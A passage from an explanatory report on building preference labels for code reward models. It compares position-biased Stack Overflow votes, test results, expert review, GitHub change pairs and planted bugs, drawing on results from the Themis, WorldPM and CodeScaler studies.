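The experiment found r = 0.08 and p = 0.21. With those values, an answer that gets 60% of the votes while shown on top has an s of 0.50, so it is no better than its rival. If it gets 55%, its s is 0.44, so the answer with fewer votes is probably better. With only 100 votes, however, the standard error of s is about 0.07, and the two answers could still be equally good.

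If the answers have swapped positions, the algorithm finds the value of s that makes the votes from both periods most likely. It doesn't use the answers' content, so it works for text and code as well as numbers.

With simulated voters, RAICR put the better answer first at least as often as sorting by popularity did, and was often more reliable after just 20 to 50 votes. Its advantage was larger after 500 votes, and RAICR was nearly perfect after 20,000. It also consistently beat a method that puts the most recently chosen answer first.

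They then gave the algorithm wrong settings, with no allowance for random votes and p set to 0.2 when the true value was 0.1 or 0.3. It still usually did much better than popularity. But when p was 0.1 and both answers started with equal votes, it did about as well as popularity after 20 votes and slightly worse after 20,000.

These simulations are a favourable test because the simulated voters follow the same model the algorithm assumes. RAICR also decided which answer to show first, so the answers could trade places as votes came in. A dataset builder has only old votes from pages sorted by score, where one answer may have been on top the whole time. In that case, the label depends entirely on p. If the top answer has 55% of the votes, it looks worse than its rival when p is 0.21, but equally good when p is 0.10.

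Nobody has measured p for the top place on Stack Overflow, and it probably varies with the number of answers and the kind of question. The algorithm would also need extending to pages with more than two answers. Burghardt and colleagues suggest simpler changes to the websites, such as showing new items in random order or hiding their scores until enough people have voted. Either change would make votes less biased, but Stack Overflow now gets so few new questions that neither would improve its archive much.

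### Running the code or asking an expert

Running the same tests on both answers in a pair gives a label that doesn't depend on readers' attention, but many existing answers don't run as written. In the audit by Yang, Hussain and Lopes, only about a quarter of the Python snippets did. If each answer in a pair had that chance of running, independently of the other, both would run in only about 7% of pairs. A developer could add the missing lines, but the tests would then partly measure the repair.

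*Themis*, the project that trained reward models for eight programming languages, gives further reasons not to rely on tests alone. Someone has to write the tests, and when language models do, they often check them against other model outputs, which can leave mistakes in place. Most real code depends on other files and libraries, so it can't run alone. This rules out testing most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at once. Speed measurements are also unreliable unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment.

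Expert reviewers can judge code that nobody can run, and they can look for specific faults, but reviewing takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues read 8,690 snippets for the security audit, whereas *WorldPM* trained on about 15 million pairs. Reviewers are more useful for checking a sample of the vote labels than for replacing them all. If experts judged 400 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the scores, they could estimate the share of correct labels to within about four percentage points. They could also estimate how much of the error comes from timing by comparing pairs in which the better answer was posted first with pairs in which it was posted second.

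### Pairs from code changes and planted bugs

*Themis* gets most of its training pairs from other sources. The largest group, about 127,000 of more than 350,000 code pairs, comes from changes that programmers made to projects on GitHub. The version before the change becomes the worse example and the version after it the better one. Turning a change into a pair takes several steps:

1. The researchers searched for changes to a single file that seemed to improve one quality, such as speed or security.
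2. They kept only changes that a project had accepted and not later reversed.
3. Several language models checked that each change had one clear purpose.
4. A language model wrote a question that either version could plausibly answer.

An accepted change is better evidence than an upvote in one respect, because people responsible for the project decided to use the code. But the newer version is always labelled as better, just as the later answer is under the age filter. A reward model could therefore learn to favour whatever revisions usually add, such as extra checks, even where they serve no purpose. Popularity still has a small influence, because the researchers used GitHub stars as one sign that a project was reputable.

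Another 55,000 pairs contain planted bugs. For each pair, a language model added errors to a working solution while keeping the code's general appearance, so the correct label is known without running either version.

Planted bugs may be easier to spot than real ones. On the *Themis* benchmark, the version of *WorldPM* fine-tuned on other preference data chose the right program in 98.7% of pairs where people had inserted bugs into short exercises, but in only 69.5% of pairs from real bug fixes on GitHub. The largest *Themis* model scored 99.8% and 93.2%, respectively. High accuracy on short exercises, which most tests of reward models use, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary software.

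The researchers also asked reward models to pick out correct programs from 40 attempts at each programming-contest problem. *WorldPM* scored 45.8 for Python on a measure of how well a model's top ten choices included fully correct solutions, compared with 97.4 for the largest *Themis* model. *CodeScaler*, whose training labels came from tests, scored 96.4 with about a ninth of *WorldPM*'s parameters. *WorldPM*'s low score may have causes other than training on votes, because another general-purpose model of similar size did even worse. Still, labels from tests are clearly better for choosing between attempts at a contest problem.

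### The votes that remain in *Themis*

*Themis* still uses some forum votes. Its first training stage includes 12,139 pairs from technical Stack Exchange sites, a little over a tenth of that stage's data. The researchers used high-scoring answers as the better examples and well-written, low-scoring ones as the worse, and they mention no adjustment for posting time. The stage also includes 7,068 pairs in which people voted between two chatbot responses.

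To see whether this stage helped, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model with and without it. They trained both versions without some extra objectives that the final models use. The table shows the percentage of benchmark pairs each version ranked correctly.

| What makes one sample better | With the first stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| It works correctly | 89.4 | 86.4 |
| It runs faster | 82.0 | 81.9 |
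| It uses less memory | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| It is easier to read and maintain | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| It is more secure | 90.2 | 89.0 |

The first stage helped most with correctness and readability and made almost no difference to speed or memory use. Most of its data came from sources other than votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Stack Exchange pairs contributed anything. Testing this would require removing only those pairs.

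### What tests leave out

A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. The *Themis* results show that reward models learn little about these qualities from correctness labels. All three models in this table have eight billion parameters.

| Training labels | Correct | Faster | Easier to read | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results (*CodeScaler*) | 87.4 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
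| *Themis*, with correctness as the only code label | 90.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| *Themis*, with labels for all five qualities | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Adding labels for speed, readability and security improved the scores for those qualities by 18 to 25 points over the version with correctness labels alone, and correctness improved slightly too. A developer who replaces votes with test results will therefore still need labels for these three qualities.

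Some Stack Overflow answers contain nothing to test. People ask why a language behaves a certain way, what an error message means, or whether to split a program into separate services. For these questions, votes at least record whether readers found an answer helpful, and an expert would often have to make the same kind of judgement.

Votes can also add information when two answers pass the same test. Two answers about undoing a change in Git may give the same command, while only one warns that it will delete uncommitted work. A test of the command would score them equally, but readers may prefer the one with the warning.

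A dataset builder could therefore use tests first, and votes only when both answers pass or neither can run. A head start probably matters most when both answers work, so for those pairs it is especially important to count only votes cast after both answers were posted, and to exclude pairs where the earlier answer's lead could come from its position.
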